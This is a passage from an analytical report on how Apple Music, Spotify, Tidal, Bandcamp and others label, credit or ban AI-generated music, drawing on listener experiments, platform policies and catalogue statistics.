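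A newer experiment found that an AI credit had no effect on liking. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) played songs with Norwegian lyrics to 400 people in Britain and the United States. Half read that a human musician had created and performed the songs, and half read that an AI model had. The two groups didn't differ in how much they liked the songs, what emotions they felt, or how beautiful and creative they found the songs. Participants did take the descriptions into account, because they gave lower ratings to songs when the musician or model was described as having behaved immorally. The researchers had planned for a small-to-medium effect of the AI credit, so they could have missed a very small one.

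### Liking a song and playing it again

Enjoyment ratings alone may not show how willing people are to replay or share AI music. *Liking Without Endorsing* (Edelblum and Poe, 2026) found that people expected to enjoy AI music less than human music, but the difference shrank once they had heard it. They remained less willing to replay or share it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88% of people preferred human-made music in principle. That preference disappeared from their ratings within 60 seconds of listening, but they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse the AI song.

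Poe explains that people "don't want to be seen liking it". That could explain why they don't share a song, but not why they don't replay it at home, where nobody is watching. The Noah Nine listener on Spotify's forum had a simpler reason. They wanted to hear only human musicians, and someone can object to how a song was made even if they enjoy it.

The timing of a label may therefore matter. Deezer's tag is on the album page, so people can see it before they press play, while their expectations are still low. YouTube Music shows its label during the song, when listeners have begun to judge the music for themselves. Deezer's tag should put more people off trying a song, while YouTube's may do more to stop them from saving it or coming back. These are guesses based on experiments with short clips, since no published study has tested either company's label this way.

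A label can also change how people listen. *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) reports an experiment with 300 people, in which listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when they believed that AI had made an instrumental piece, even when a human had composed it. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes a companion study in which people heard uncredited music by Beethoven, Debussy and others. Those who suspected that a computer had made it were less likely to imagine a story. If a detection tool wrongly flags a human musician's songs, the musician could lose some of their listeners' attention as well as plays.

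Of the measures in these experiments, willingness to pay is the closest to real behaviour. Most of the other experiments measured ratings or intentions after a few short clips. A streaming service could get much better evidence by showing the label to a random half of its listeners for a few months, then comparing how often each half finished, saved and replayed the same songs. It would also learn whether listeners skip AI music, as 40% told Ipsos they would.

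*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI labels in social media, cites a study in which news readers preferred detailed disclosures about AI but trusted the articles less and were less willing to subscribe after seeing the disclosures. Listeners could likewise ask for labels and then think less of a service when they see how many songs have them.

### What people assume when there is no label

Once some songs carry an AI label, listeners may conclude that people made all the others. The music experiments above compare an AI credit with a human credit or with no information, so they don't test this directly. None of them gave listeners a catalogue in which only some of the AI songs had labels.

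The best evidence comes from images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested AI labels on pictures that accompanied true and false claims. According to *Unspectacular Feed*'s summary, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated pictures, as intended. But the labels also made people more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI-generated ones. People treated a label about how a picture was made as a guide to whether the claim was true.

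*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the similar possibility that readers will assume unlabelled writing is human and trust it more, but this is not a finding about music. A song doesn't usually make a claim that listeners could wrongly believe. Their more likely mistake would be to credit a human with a performance that never took place, and perhaps to pay or follow an artist who doesn't exist.

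People tend to assume that a human made the music they like. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, 94.1% of those in the unlabelled group who preferred the AI version of the calm music believed that a human had composed it. Judging by the percentages, that group had only about 50 people and the study used very few pieces of music. Stammer and colleagues found that the more human an AI track sounded to listeners, the more they tended to like it, across 76 tracks. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports the same pattern for pictures. These results can't show whether people like a work because they think a human made it or think a human made it because they like it.

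How far a listener should trust a missing label depends on where they found the song. If a service labels 90% of its fully AI-generated tracks and never labels a human one by mistake, and half of 10,000 new uploads are AI-generated, 4,500 uploads get a label. The other 500 AI-generated tracks make up about 9% of the 5,500 unlabelled uploads. Among 10,000 ordinary plays, perhaps 200 are of AI-generated tracks. At the same labelling rate, 20 of those plays would be unlabelled, or about 0.2% of the 9,820 unlabelled plays.

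For someone who mostly plays familiar artists, a missing label is a fairly reliable sign that a song isn't AI-generated, but that listener has little need for it. It is much less reliable for a new song by an unknown artist, which is when listeners are most likely to look for a label. Partly AI-generated songs may carry no label on either service, which makes a missing label even less reliable.

This also rewards people who avoid detection. Listeners in Friedrichsen and colleagues' study would pay as much for AI songs as for human ones if nobody told them the songs were AI. If labels teach listeners to assume that unlabeled songs are human-made, an AI track that escapes the label keeps its full value and may also gain some trust. YouTube and Deezer could reduce the problem by stating in the label's explanation that unlabeled songs may also contain AI, though few people will tap through to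 read it.

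## Apple Music and Spotify: labels for tracks and for artist profiles

Apple Music and Spotify both depend heavily on suppliers to declare AI use. Apple requires record labels and distributors to tag releases that contain AI-generated material, and it plans to show listeners a "Made With AI" label. Spotify lets musicians credit AI for individual parts of a song, but its most visible AI label goes on artist profiles that present a realistic image of a person who doesn't exist.

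### Apple's Transparency Tags

On 4 March 2026 Apple told its industry partners about Transparency Tags, which are entries in the data file that accompanies a release. 9to5Mac's *Apple Music introduces metadata tags to disclose AI-generated content* quotes the definitions of the four tags, each of which applies when AI generated a "material portion" of what it covers.

| Tag | What AI generated a material portion of |
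|---|---|
| Track | The sound recording |
| Composition | The lyrics or another part of the written song |
| Artwork | The album cover, still or moving |
| Music Video | The visuals |

A release can carry several tags. If a band plays a song that a model wrote, the supplier should use the Composition tag without the Track tag. YouTube can't make that distinction with its single label.

Reports in March differed on whether the tags were compulsory. PPC Land (2026) called the system mandatory, while MacRumors later wrote that Apple had described the tags as optional. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* explains that suppliers could use the tags immediately but would eventually have to use them for new releases.

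On 20 August, Apple told its partners in an email quoted by MacRumors that they must tag "any instance where AI was used to create a material portion of the content". This includes tracks "primarily derived from a generative AI service", so a song made in Suno needs a tag even if the user wrote the lyrics.

Other songs are harder to classify. Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) repeated Apple's phrase "materially generated using AI" and added, "whatever that means." Apple's threshold looks lower than YouTube's "primarily", because part of a song can be material without being most of it. If a person sings over a generated backing, the song might get no label on YouTube Music, but the supplier should almost certainly tag the recording for Apple. A recording whose only generated part is a tambourine probably doesn't need a tag.

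In March, Apple let each partner decide what qualified as AI content, much as partners already choose genres and credits. The August rule made tagging compulsory but kept the phrase "material portion", so two distributors could still disagree about whether the same generated string section requires a tag.

### The "Made With AI" label

Apple said in August that listeners would see the new label "later this year". No report of a launch had appeared by early December. The distributor DistroKid tells its customers that Spotify and Apple Music already show AI credits to listeners, which seems to conflict with Apple's email. DistroKid may only be describing where it sends the information.

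Alston (2026) reports in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* that the label will cover tagged music, compositions, artwork and videos. That could be unfair to a band that plays every note on an album but uses AI to make the cover. If "Made With AI" appears beside the album title, most people will assume it refers to the music. Apple could prevent the misunderstanding by naming the part that AI made, since the supplier's tag already identifies it.

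In October Apple added a fifth tag, Persona, to its delivery guide for suppliers. Apple (2026) says it is for an artist who presents as "a photorealistic depiction of a human being who does not exist", which is very close to the definition Spotify had published two months earlier. Apple's sample file attaches the tag to a track, so the distributor would declare the persona as part of a release, whereas on Spotify the artist declares it once for the whole profile. It isn't clear whether Apple's listeners will see different wording for a persona.

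### Suppliers who don't declare

When Apple introduced the tags, Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content* pointed out that the company had no apparent way to enforce them. According to Belfiore's *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* (2026), Apple told suppliers in the August email that it could check their tags. But MacRumors' account of the email mentions no penalty for leaving a tag off.

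The delivery guide lists the artwork tag, the only one that applies to a whole album, as optional, with the note "If omitted, none is assumed." This is consistent with the August rule, because most albums have nothing to declare and the file format has to allow for them. But it means that Apple's system treats a blank entry the same whether the supplier is honest or dishonest. Apple is stricter about other information. It rejects a release if an audio file doesn't match its checksum, a code used to verify that the file arrived intact, and it warns that incomplete songwriter credits may delay royalties.

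Apple's detection tool could identify tracks that use AI but that suppliers left untagged, although Schusser said in April that the company still relied on suppliers to disclose AI use. Apple was evidently using the tool to count AI music by then. The tags were only a month old and not yet compulsory when Schusser gave the share of uploads that were fully AI-generated, so that figure can't have come from declarations alone. Apple therefore probably has its own assessment of many tracks whose suppliers declared nothing.

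Apple hasn't said publicly what it does when the tool and the supplier disagree. It could add the label itself, hold back the release or ask the distributor for an explanation. Asking first seems best, because detection tools make mistakes and the distributor can request recording files from the musician. Overruling suppliers would have a precedent, since Apple reserves the right to change the genre they choose for each release.

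### Spotify's 2025 policy and the 75 million tracks

On 25 September 2025, Spotify announced a policy on impersonation, spam and AI credits. It said it would allow an imitation of a singer's voice only if the singer had authorised it. It also promised to act faster when someone uploads music to another artist's profile, whether or not AI made the music. In 2026 it added a feature that lets artists approve releases before they appear under their names.

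Spotify's spam rules cover mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to manipulate search results and artificially short tracks. The company planned a filter that would identify spam tracks and their uploaders and stop recommending them. It said it would introduce the filter cautiously to avoid penalising the wrong people. Spotify's total payouts had grown from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, which made the service a more attractive target for spammers.

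The same announcement contains a widely misreported figure. Spotify said it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months, a period it described as "marked by the explosion of generative AI tools". Hinton (2025), in *Spotify announces AI crackdown, removes 75 million tracks from platform*, misreported this as 75 million tracks "made with generative AI tools". eWeek's headline, *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown* (2025), has the same error. Spotify didn't say how many of the tracks were AI-generated, and people can upload duplicates or 31-second songs without using AI.

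Deezer's counts suggest that most of the 75 million tracks Spotify removed weren't fully AI-generated. Deezer detected 13.4 million fully AI-generated tracks in all of 2025, less than a fifth of Spotify's figure. Spotify removed about 205,000 tracks a day on average, nearly twice as many as Deezer received each day, AI-generated or not, in September 2025. Spotify may get more AI music than Deezer, but it would need several times as much for AI tracks to make up most of its removals.

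Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reported the figure on the day of the announcement, so it covers roughly September 2024 to September 2025. Spotify hadn't introduced the new filter by then, so the figure can't show how well the filter or any of the 2026 measures worked.

### AI credits

Spotify launched a test version of its AI credits on 16 April 2026, and DistroKid was the first distributor to support them, according to We Rave You (2026). The credits use a shared industry standard and appear alongside songwriter and producer credits.

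Each credit applies to one role in a song, such as the lyrics, vocals, an instrument or production. Spotify tells distributors to use an AI credit only if AI fully generated the contribution. If a person and a model both contribute to the same role, Spotify asks for separate credits. For example, a song with a human lead singer and a generated choir could credit both for vocals. DistroKid says pitch correction and AI-assisted mixing don't need AI credits.

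Spotify's AI credits give listeners more detail than "Made With AI", but few people are likely to see them. They appear only in the mobile app, where the listener has to open the song credits or scroll down while the song plays. Spotify doesn't combine them into a label for the whole track, even if AI filled every role. The credits are also optional, and only some distributors support them. Spotify's *AI Credits* warns listeners that a song without these credits may still contain AI.

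Spotify said in August that it was receiving "tens of thousands" of AI credits a day. One song can have several credits. If Spotify receives 50,000 credits a day and the average generated song has four, the credits would cover 12,500 songs. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, so if Spotify receives a similar number, about one in seven would have credits. The real share could be quite different, but it is probably well below half.

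### What triggers the AI persona label

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced its AI persona label, which it calls a badge. The label applies when an artist's public identity appears to be a photorealistic, AI-generated person. Spotify considers the name and images on the profile, including album covers that represent the artist.

The label on an artist's profile doesn't depend on how the artist makes the music. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* says a labelled artist's songs may be fully human-made, fully AI-generated or a mixture. A profile with a cartoon robot or a photograph of a beach shouldn't get the label, even if a model generated every song, because nobody would mistake the picture for the singer.

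Spotify says listeners dislike finding out that an artist who seemed human is AI-generated. Fortune (2026) gives the Velvet Sundown, a fake band from 2025, as an example. The listener on Spotify's forum who deleted Noah Nine's songs had the same complaint. Spotify also argues that it can determine whether an artist is a real person more clearly than how much AI went into a song. That is plausible, because deciding whether a singer exists doesn't require a rule about how many AI-generated instruments are too many.

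Artists can declare their personas in Spotify for Artists, the website where they manage their profiles, but Spotify also reviews profiles itself. It is starting with artists whose audiences exceed a size it hasn't published. Spotify says these reviews will cover the vast majority of profiles that people visit. They won't cover someone like Michael Smith, who spread his bots' plays across a huge number of obscure songs.

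Spotify planned to start showing the label in mid-September. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) listed profiles, search results and playlists as the places where it would appear. Spotify's help page for listeners now includes profiles and search results but describes playlist rows as "coming soon". Until the label is added there, someone listening to a friend's playlist won't see it unless they open the artist's profile.

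By default, Spotify also leaves artists labeled as AI personas out of its editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations. Listeners can change this for themselves by deliberately engaging with AI personas, for example by following one. Deezer offers no comparable way to get AI music back into recommendations.

#### Appeals

If Spotify labels an artist's profile after a review, the profile shows "Likely AI Persona" and the artist gets a notification. The artist can appeal or confirm that the persona is AI-generated, which changes the wording to "AI Persona". If the artist does nothing, the label stays. Spotify makes the final decision and may review the profile again if the artist later changes the name, picture or biography.

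This process is better than the one many musicians get when a detection tool flags a song. The artist deals directly with Spotify instead of going through a distributor, and a real person should be able to prove they exist fairly easily. An artist who declares a persona by mistake has to contact Spotify to remove the label.

A human songwriter who uses a generated portrait to stay anonymous would still lose recommendations, because they meet Spotify's definition even if they play every instrument. Replacing the portrait with a drawing should fix the problem, but they would have to know the rule.

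Spotify also has a "Verified by Spotify" badge for artists it has judged to be human, which AI personas can't get. The badge verifies the artist rather than the song, so a verified musician can still release an AI-generated track. CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* incorrectly described it as showing whether a person or AI created a song.

### One songwriter and one invented singer

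Suppose Nora, a songwriter with real photographs on her profile, has released her own recordings for ten years. She writes lyrics for a new song and has a generator supply the melody, vocals and instruments. Velia is an invented singer with a realistic generated portrait and 200 fully generated songs. The table applies if Apple has launched its label and both artists' distributors support Spotify's credits.

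| What the supplier declares | What Apple Music shows | What Spotify shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's AI use | "Made With AI" on the new song | AI credits for the generated parts, with Nora credited for the lyrics |
| Nothing about Nora's song | No label, unless Apple acts on its own detection | No AI credits |
| Everything about Velia | "Made With AI" on all 200 songs | AI credits on all 200 songs and "AI Persona" on the profile |
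| Nothing about Velia | No labels, unless Apple acts on its own detection | No AI credits, but "Likely AI Persona" if her audience is large enough for a review |

If Nora is honest, Apple's label is easier to notice, but Spotify's credits explain what she did. Spotify puts no AI label on her profile in either case, which seems right for somebody with one generated song. But a listener who wants to avoid generated music would have to check the credits of every song, even songs by artists they know are human.

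Spotify's design works better when Velia's owner lies. Its reviewers can recognise a fake portrait without analysing any of the songs, and they need only one decision to put a warning on the profile that carries all 200. Apple would have to act on its detection tool's results to do the same.

However, Velia's owner can avoid Spotify's label by replacing the portrait with a drawing of a fox. The same songs would then no longer fall under the rule that keeps AI personas out of recommendations. Spotify says it also tries not to recommend spam or low-effort content, so it might still not recommend some of them. On Apple Music, the new picture would not change the Track and Composition tags. Apple's design is therefore better for listeners who object to generated music itself, provided that Apple enforces it.

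### Should services rely on declarations?

The best argument for declarations is that the people who made a song know things about it that no software can detect from the audio. Nora, for example, knows that she wrote the words and the generator produced the melody.

Relying on declarations also protects musicians from false accusations like the one against Zao, because a service would label a human-made song only if the artist or distributor made a mistake.

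Spotify adds that AI use is "a spectrum, not a binary", so the industry shouldn't have to classify every song as AI or not AI. It promised in 2025 not to rank songs lower because musicians disclosed how they made them. This is sensible, because people are more likely to be honest if it doesn't put them at a disadvantage. Apple presents its tags as a first step towards transparency and lets its partners decide when to apply them, since they can at least ask the artist how a song was made.

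But someone who wants to deceive listeners won't declare AI use on an upload form. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* describes Slime Dot, an R&B act with more than 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. Slime Dot denied being an "AI artist" in an interview with GQ in May, but 404 Media didn't believe it.

Spotify accepts this argument for artist profiles, where it says it "won't rely on self-disclosure alone", but it still relies on declarations for AI credits. Spotify's reason is that the amount of AI in a song is hard to judge. This is true of Nora's song but much less true of Velia's. Spotify could keep detailed credits for mixed cases and still check whether a catalogue of 200 songs is entirely generated.

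Spotify's persona rules also give small acts a reason to stay silent. An AI persona with 50 listeners loses recommendations if its owner declares it, but can keep them if the owner says nothing and the audience is too small for a review. Spotify hopes artists will be as open about personas as they have been about AI credits, but artists don't lose recommendations for disclosing AI use in the credits. Listener reports, which Spotify plans to accept in the coming months, may catch some of these acts. A fairer rule would let small acts that declare themselves keep their recommendations until Spotify starts reviewing undeclared acts of the same size.

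Apple can more easily combine the two methods because it has both a compulsory declaration and a detection tool. It could accept the supplier's answer for most songs and question only those where the tool's result strongly contradicts it. If a distributor repeatedly delivered hundreds of generated songs without tags, Apple could require evidence before accepting more. This would put pressure on the suppliers most likely to be lying, without automatically labelling every musician whose songs the tool misidentifies. Apple would also need enough staff to handle disputes, and a penalty that distributors know about in advance.

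## Tidal's move from labels to a ban

On 24 November 2026 the streaming service Tidal announced that from 9 December it would delete fully AI-generated tracks from its catalogue and refuse new ones. Less than five months earlier, it had promised to accept such tracks as long as it could label them and withhold royalties. Tidal is much smaller than Spotify or Apple Music. According to 404 Media, it has a reputation for high-quality audio and for giving artists a larger share of the money.

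### Five months of labels

Tidal published its first AI policy on 29 June and stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated tracks the same day. On 15 July it was due to start showing an "AI" badge beside these tracks and removing any that impersonated artists or were linked to fraud. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* stressed that the policy was not a ban.

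Tidal also let listeners block labelled tracks. According to the August version of Tidal's *AI Policy*, these tracks won't play once a listener has changed the setting, and they drop out of recommendations within a few days. This filter is stronger than the one Deezer announced in October, which so far covers only search.

None of this stopped the uploads. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal at its parent company, Block, said in November that labelling the tracks and withholding royalties hadn't been enough. A distributor usually sends a song to many services at once, so an uploader who earns nothing on Tidal can still earn money elsewhere and has no reason to leave Tidal off the list. The ban should keep the songs off Tidal, but it too gives people little reason to stop making them.

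| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2026 | No royalties for fully AI-generated tracks | In force |
| 15 July 2026 | AI badge, and removal of impersonations and fraud | In force, with over 65,000 suspected impersonations removed |
| 9 December 2026 | New tracks refused and deletions begin | Planned |
| Early 2027 | Deletions finished | Planned |

### 27 million or 29 million tracks

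Tidal's tools classed 43% of the tracks delivered in the 90 days before the announcement as fully AI-generated. On 6 November the share passed 60%. Houghton (2026) reports in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* that about 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of the catalogue, now carry the AI tag, and that 94% of them came from Suno. Andersen expects Tidal to delete 29 million tracks in all and to refuse 80,000 to 85,000 a day.

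Most headlines give the total as 29 million, but the Irish Times' *Tidal bans AI-generated music, plans to delete 27m songs* (2026) uses the lower figure. Boles (2026) points out in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* that none of the reports explains the gap.

Most likely, 27 million is the number of tracks already tagged and 29 million is a forecast. AI tracks keep arriving at 80,000 to 85,000 a day until the ban starts, which would add about 1.2 million in the 15 days between the announcement and the deadline. The rest of the difference could be older tracks that Tidal expects to find as it keeps scanning, or the count of 27 million may have been slightly out of date.

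The daily figure looks plausible. If 80,000 to 85,000 tracks are 43% of deliveries, Tidal receives about 190,000 tracks a day, close to Deezer's roughly 180,000. The two companies use different detection tools, so the agreement is reassuring. Their total counts of AI tracks are further apart, and Deezer's had passed 42 million by August. Tidal may have received fewer in 2025, or its tool may have missed many.

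Tidal also found that 96% of the tagged tracks had no streams in the previous three months. Andersen concluded from this that 96% of AI songs "receive zero plays at all", which overstates the finding. A song last played in May would count as unplayed, and around seven million of the tracks had been on Tidal for less than three months. Houghton goes further and writes that 96% of listeners ignore the music. As GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) explains, the percentage describes recordings and doesn't count the people who play them.

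### How the ban is supposed to work

Tidal will remove tracks that distributors have labelled as fully AI-generated or that its own tools identify as such, according to Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026). Tidal no longer allows distributors to deliver these tracks and will reject any whose metadata identifies them as made solely with AI. The same rules apply to Tidal Upload, which independent artists use to post music directly.

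Tidal now rejects any track declared as AI music, so distributors have an incentive to leave the declaration blank, which at least gets the track past the first check. Press accounts of the announcement mention no penalty for a distributor that keeps delivering AI music without declaring it. Tidal will therefore have to rely heavily on detection to enforce the ban.

Tidal detects AI-generated music with software from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of IRCAM, a French institute for research on music and sound. The company claims 99% accuracy and a false positive rate below 0.02%, but its software missed more than a quarter of the generated tracks in the *MUSEBENCH* tests.

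#### Partly AI-generated songs

Tidal still allows music made with AI assistance. Its August policy defined AI-generated recordings as those "wholly generated using generative artificial intelligence", and Tidal accepted that a 99% AI-generated track might go unlabelled. Tidal also said it would take no action over AI-generated compositions, so a band can record a song written by AI.

Tidal said in August that it would expand its actions to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection became more reliable. At the time, that meant Tidal would label such a song as AI-generated and the musician would lose some royalties. If Tidal applies the same plan to the ban, it could delete the song.

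Every track that qualifies for Tidal's AI label is now due for deletion under the ban, and partly AI-generated songs don't get the label. Unless Tidal extends it to them, subscribers will soon see hardly any AI labels, even though plenty of songs will still contain generated parts. In its November survey, Deezer found that 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well as on fully AI-generated tracks.

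#### Appeals

Artists can appeal. The August policy directed them to a support form, and GeekRadar found that Tidal's guide still included that option after the announcement. Boles, who had seen no appeals process in the press reports, wanted Tidal to publish one before 9 December.

However, in its August wording, Tidal offers the appeal to artists who "did not use AI to create the recording". Someone who sings over an AI-generated backing doesn't meet that condition, although the ban isn't supposed to cover her song. She is also among the artists most likely to need an appeal, because detection tools can flag songs like hers. Tidal should open the form to anyone who performed on the recording.

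It isn't clear whether a song stays available while Tidal considers an appeal. This mattered less when the worst outcome was a badge and lost royalties. Now a musician could send fans a link to a new single and find that Tidal has removed it.

### Reasons to delete the songs

Tidal mainly argues that human musicians get lost among "tracks no one asked for". Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*, quotes Tidal's response to the objection that new songs by human musicians often go unheard too. Tidal agreed that artists need time to build an audience but said that AI music now arrives on such a scale that it buries them.

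That argument is convincing for new releases, where AI tracks can make up more than half of a day's deliveries, but less so for the whole catalogue, where they make up about one track in 16. Listeners are also unlikely to come across AI tracks that get few or no plays.

The 96% figure also supports a narrower rule better than it supports a ban. Deezer plans to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months, which would remove most of the same tracks without affecting songs that have an audience. Tidal's figure shows that listeners would lose little from a full ban, but it doesn't justify removing the remaining 4%, about 1.1 million tracks. Bots may account for many of those tracks' plays, as Deezer found on its own service, but Tidal could already remove tracks linked to fraud.

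Impersonation is a stronger reason for a ban. GeekRadar notes that withholding royalties does little for a fan who searches for a singer and finds a recording credited to the wrong person. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, reports that Tidal had already taken down over 65,000 tracks suspected of falsely using artists' names. It didn't need a general ban to remove them, but it had to suspect impersonation in each case. Under the new rule, it only has to establish that a model made the recording. The ban won't help when a person records the fake, or when a distributor attaches a genuine song to the wrong profile.

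Houghton and Boles both mention the cost of keeping tens of millions of files that almost nobody plays. Storage is probably a small part of that cost. If each track takes up 20 megabytes, 27 million tracks need 540 terabytes, and storing one copy at two cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $11,000 a month. Tidal presumably keeps more than one copy, and it also has to index the songs and consider them for search results. But the ban won't save the cost of detection, because Tidal still has to scan songs before it can refuse them.

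Houghton suggests that Tidal has a commercial motive because it sees music by humans as its best way to stand out from larger rivals. This may be the most sensible reason for the ban. Tidal doesn't have to carry everything, and a small service can't offer much that Spotify lacks. Subscribers who care about sound quality may well also care who played the instruments.

### Reasons to keep them

The most serious objection is that Tidal will delete some human musicians' work. If 27 million tracks are 6.3% of the catalogue, it has about 430 million in total, and roughly 400 million of them carry no AI tag. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, scanning that many human-made tracks would wrongly flag about 80,000, and new deliveries would add around 20 a day. Ircam Amplify says its true rate is lower than 0.02%, but the *MUSEBENCH* results suggest it could be far higher.

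Tom Shear, who records electronic music as Assemblage 23, has replied to this objection. In an interview about Bandcamp's ban for Side-Line's *After Bandcamp’s ‘No AI’ ban*, he said wrong detections would be extremely rare and people could correct them. One track in 5,000 is rare, but somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected, and many of the musicians in a catalogue this large have retired or died. Tidal could prevent many of these mistakes by ignoring flags on recordings released before music generators existed.

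Some listeners also like AI music. Until December, Tidal's setting let people who disliked it avoid it while others kept listening. The ban takes that choice away. Shear, who was pleased with Bandcamp's ban, said of people who love an AI song, "I'd certainly never argue they should be deprived of listening to it."

AI songs turned out to be common in the playlists of Deezer's new users. If Tidal's subscribers are at all similar, many of them will find a song missing from a playlist, though very few people will probably notice the removal of most individual tracks. Tidal can answer that those who do notice can hear the songs on other services, but it could at least tell them which song it removed and why.

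A third objection is that the word "wholly" leaves a lot of room for songs that use AI, which many people think, according to *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music, Deleting 29 Million Songs From The App* (Parrish, 2026). A token human part might be enough to avoid the ban, as with YouTube's payout rule. Tidal replied in August that detection tools weren't reliable enough for a stricter rule and that it wanted to avoid false positives. This is a good reason, because although a narrow ban lets through some songs Tidal would rather exclude, a broad one would remove more musicians who had used AI for part of a recording.

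In June, Tidal acknowledged a debate over whether songs from "fairly and properly licensed" AI models should earn royalties. The ban, as reported, settles that question at least for now, because it makes no exception for such songs, even if the model's developer paid musicians for its training data.

### Bandcamp's broader ban

Andersen called Tidal the first digital service provider to ban AI music. Landymore treats Bandcamp as an exception because it mainly sells music rather than streaming it. Qobuz, a small high-fidelity streaming service, is a stronger counterexample. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) reported in June that Qobuz already prohibited fully AI-generated content, although Giella lists Qobuz among the services that label AI music and exclude it from recommendations.

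Bandcamp announced its ban on 13 January 2026. The music technology site CDM quotes its two rules, which prohibit music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" and the use of AI to impersonate "other artists or styles". The first rule is much broader than Tidal's. A song with a human singer and an AI-generated backing can stay on Tidal, but it would probably break Bandcamp's rule. Ars Technica's headline, *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), wrongly limits the ban to music made entirely by AI.

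The law firm CMS notes in *AI-Generated Music* (2026) that musicians already use AI for everyday jobs such as pitch correction and isolating vocals. Bandcamp's phrase "substantial part" presumably isn't meant to cover these uses, but Bandcamp doesn't say how much AI use counts as substantial.

Bandcamp's enforcement is different too. It asks users to report suspicious music, has its staff review the reports, and reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI-generated". CMS doubts this will work well, since most people can't recognise AI music by ear. Shear believes Bandcamp also uses software, but he gives no evidence.

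Within days of the announcement, musicians complained that Bandcamp had deleted their accounts or hidden them from search. Side-Line collected about ten such reports, mostly from social media and comment threads. Many are unverified, and some don't show that AI was the reason.

The best-documented case is Moonvampire, a darkwave act from Kazakhstan. A Reddit user reported the act to Bandcamp, citing its rapid releases and other users' suspicions. Bandcamp replied that it had reviewed the content, found a violation and removed it. The artist denied ever using AI in music and said the biggest tracks combined instrumentals bought from online marketplaces with newly recorded vocals. The artist shared screenshots, but other users weren't persuaded. Deezer had also flagged the music.

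The artist and Deezer could both be right, because a musician who buys an instrumental online may not know that a model generated it. A song that uses it could violate Bandcamp's rule even though the musician acted honestly. Under Tidal's rule, the song should stay up because a person sang on it, but Tidal's tool might still flag it, and the musician would then have to prove that the voice was real.

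## Common labels: the industry's scheme and legal duties

A song with a human singer and an AI-generated backing can stay on Tidal, probably breaks Bandcamp's rules and may get a label on YouTube Music. In July 2026 eight music organisations proposed two labels that every service could use. The European Union, China and California have laws on marking AI-generated audio, but only China's clearly requires the services that distribute songs to label them.

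### Two labels for recordings

The organisations announced their voluntary scheme on 10 July in IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026). IFPI represents record companies worldwide, the RIAA represents them in the United States, and A2IM, IMPALA and WIN represent independent ones. The scheme's other backers are the Grammys, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations.

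The "AI-Generated" label is for recordings in which AI made all or "the primary portion" of the creative elements. Any one of these is enough:

- an AI-generated lead vocal
- an AI-generated key instrumental performance
- music generated entirely from prompts

The "AI-Assisted" label is for recordings that people substantially created but that include some expressive elements supplied by AI. People must have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. Neither label covers AI-written songs, cover art or music videos, but Apple's tags cover all three.

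Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms* describes the icons, which would appear beside a track, as the "explicit" marker does. AI-generated songs get "AI" in white capitals on a black tile, and AI-assisted songs get "ai" in lowercase on a white tile. Few listeners will guess that the capitals mean a song is AI-generated rather than AI-assisted.

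The "AI-Generated" label also covers some recordings with human performers. A singer who performs over a generated backing gets the same label as someone who typed a prompt into Suno, although IFPI says the scheme separates "wholly AI recordings" from those where artists used AI in limited ways. Mitch Glazier, the RIAA's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that many fans don't mind AI music if they know whether a human took part, according to Music Business Worldwide. The label wouldn't tell those fans that a person sang on the recording.

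YouTube uses three thresholds for AI involvement. Creators must disclose fully or partially AI-made music in their videos, YouTube Music labels songs that AI "primarily" created, and only "fully AI" tracks lose subscription payouts. The YouTube columns below are inferences from its published wording.

| How the song was made | Industry label | Disclosure on a YouTube video | YouTube Music label | Loses YouTube subscription payouts |
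|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generator made everything from a prompt | AI-Generated | Required | Yes | Yes |
| A person sings over a generated backing | AI-Generated | Probably required | Unclear | Probably not |
| A generated voice sings lead over a real band | AI-Generated | Probably required | Unclear | Probably not |
| A person sings with a band and generated backing vocals | AI-Assisted | Probably required | No | No |
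| A band plays and sings a song that a model wrote | None | Unclear | Probably not | No |

The industry's scheme is clearer for recordings that mix human and AI work because it lists the parts that count. People could still argue about whether a guitar part is "key", but that is easier to settle than whether AI "primarily" created a song.

### Services keep their own labels

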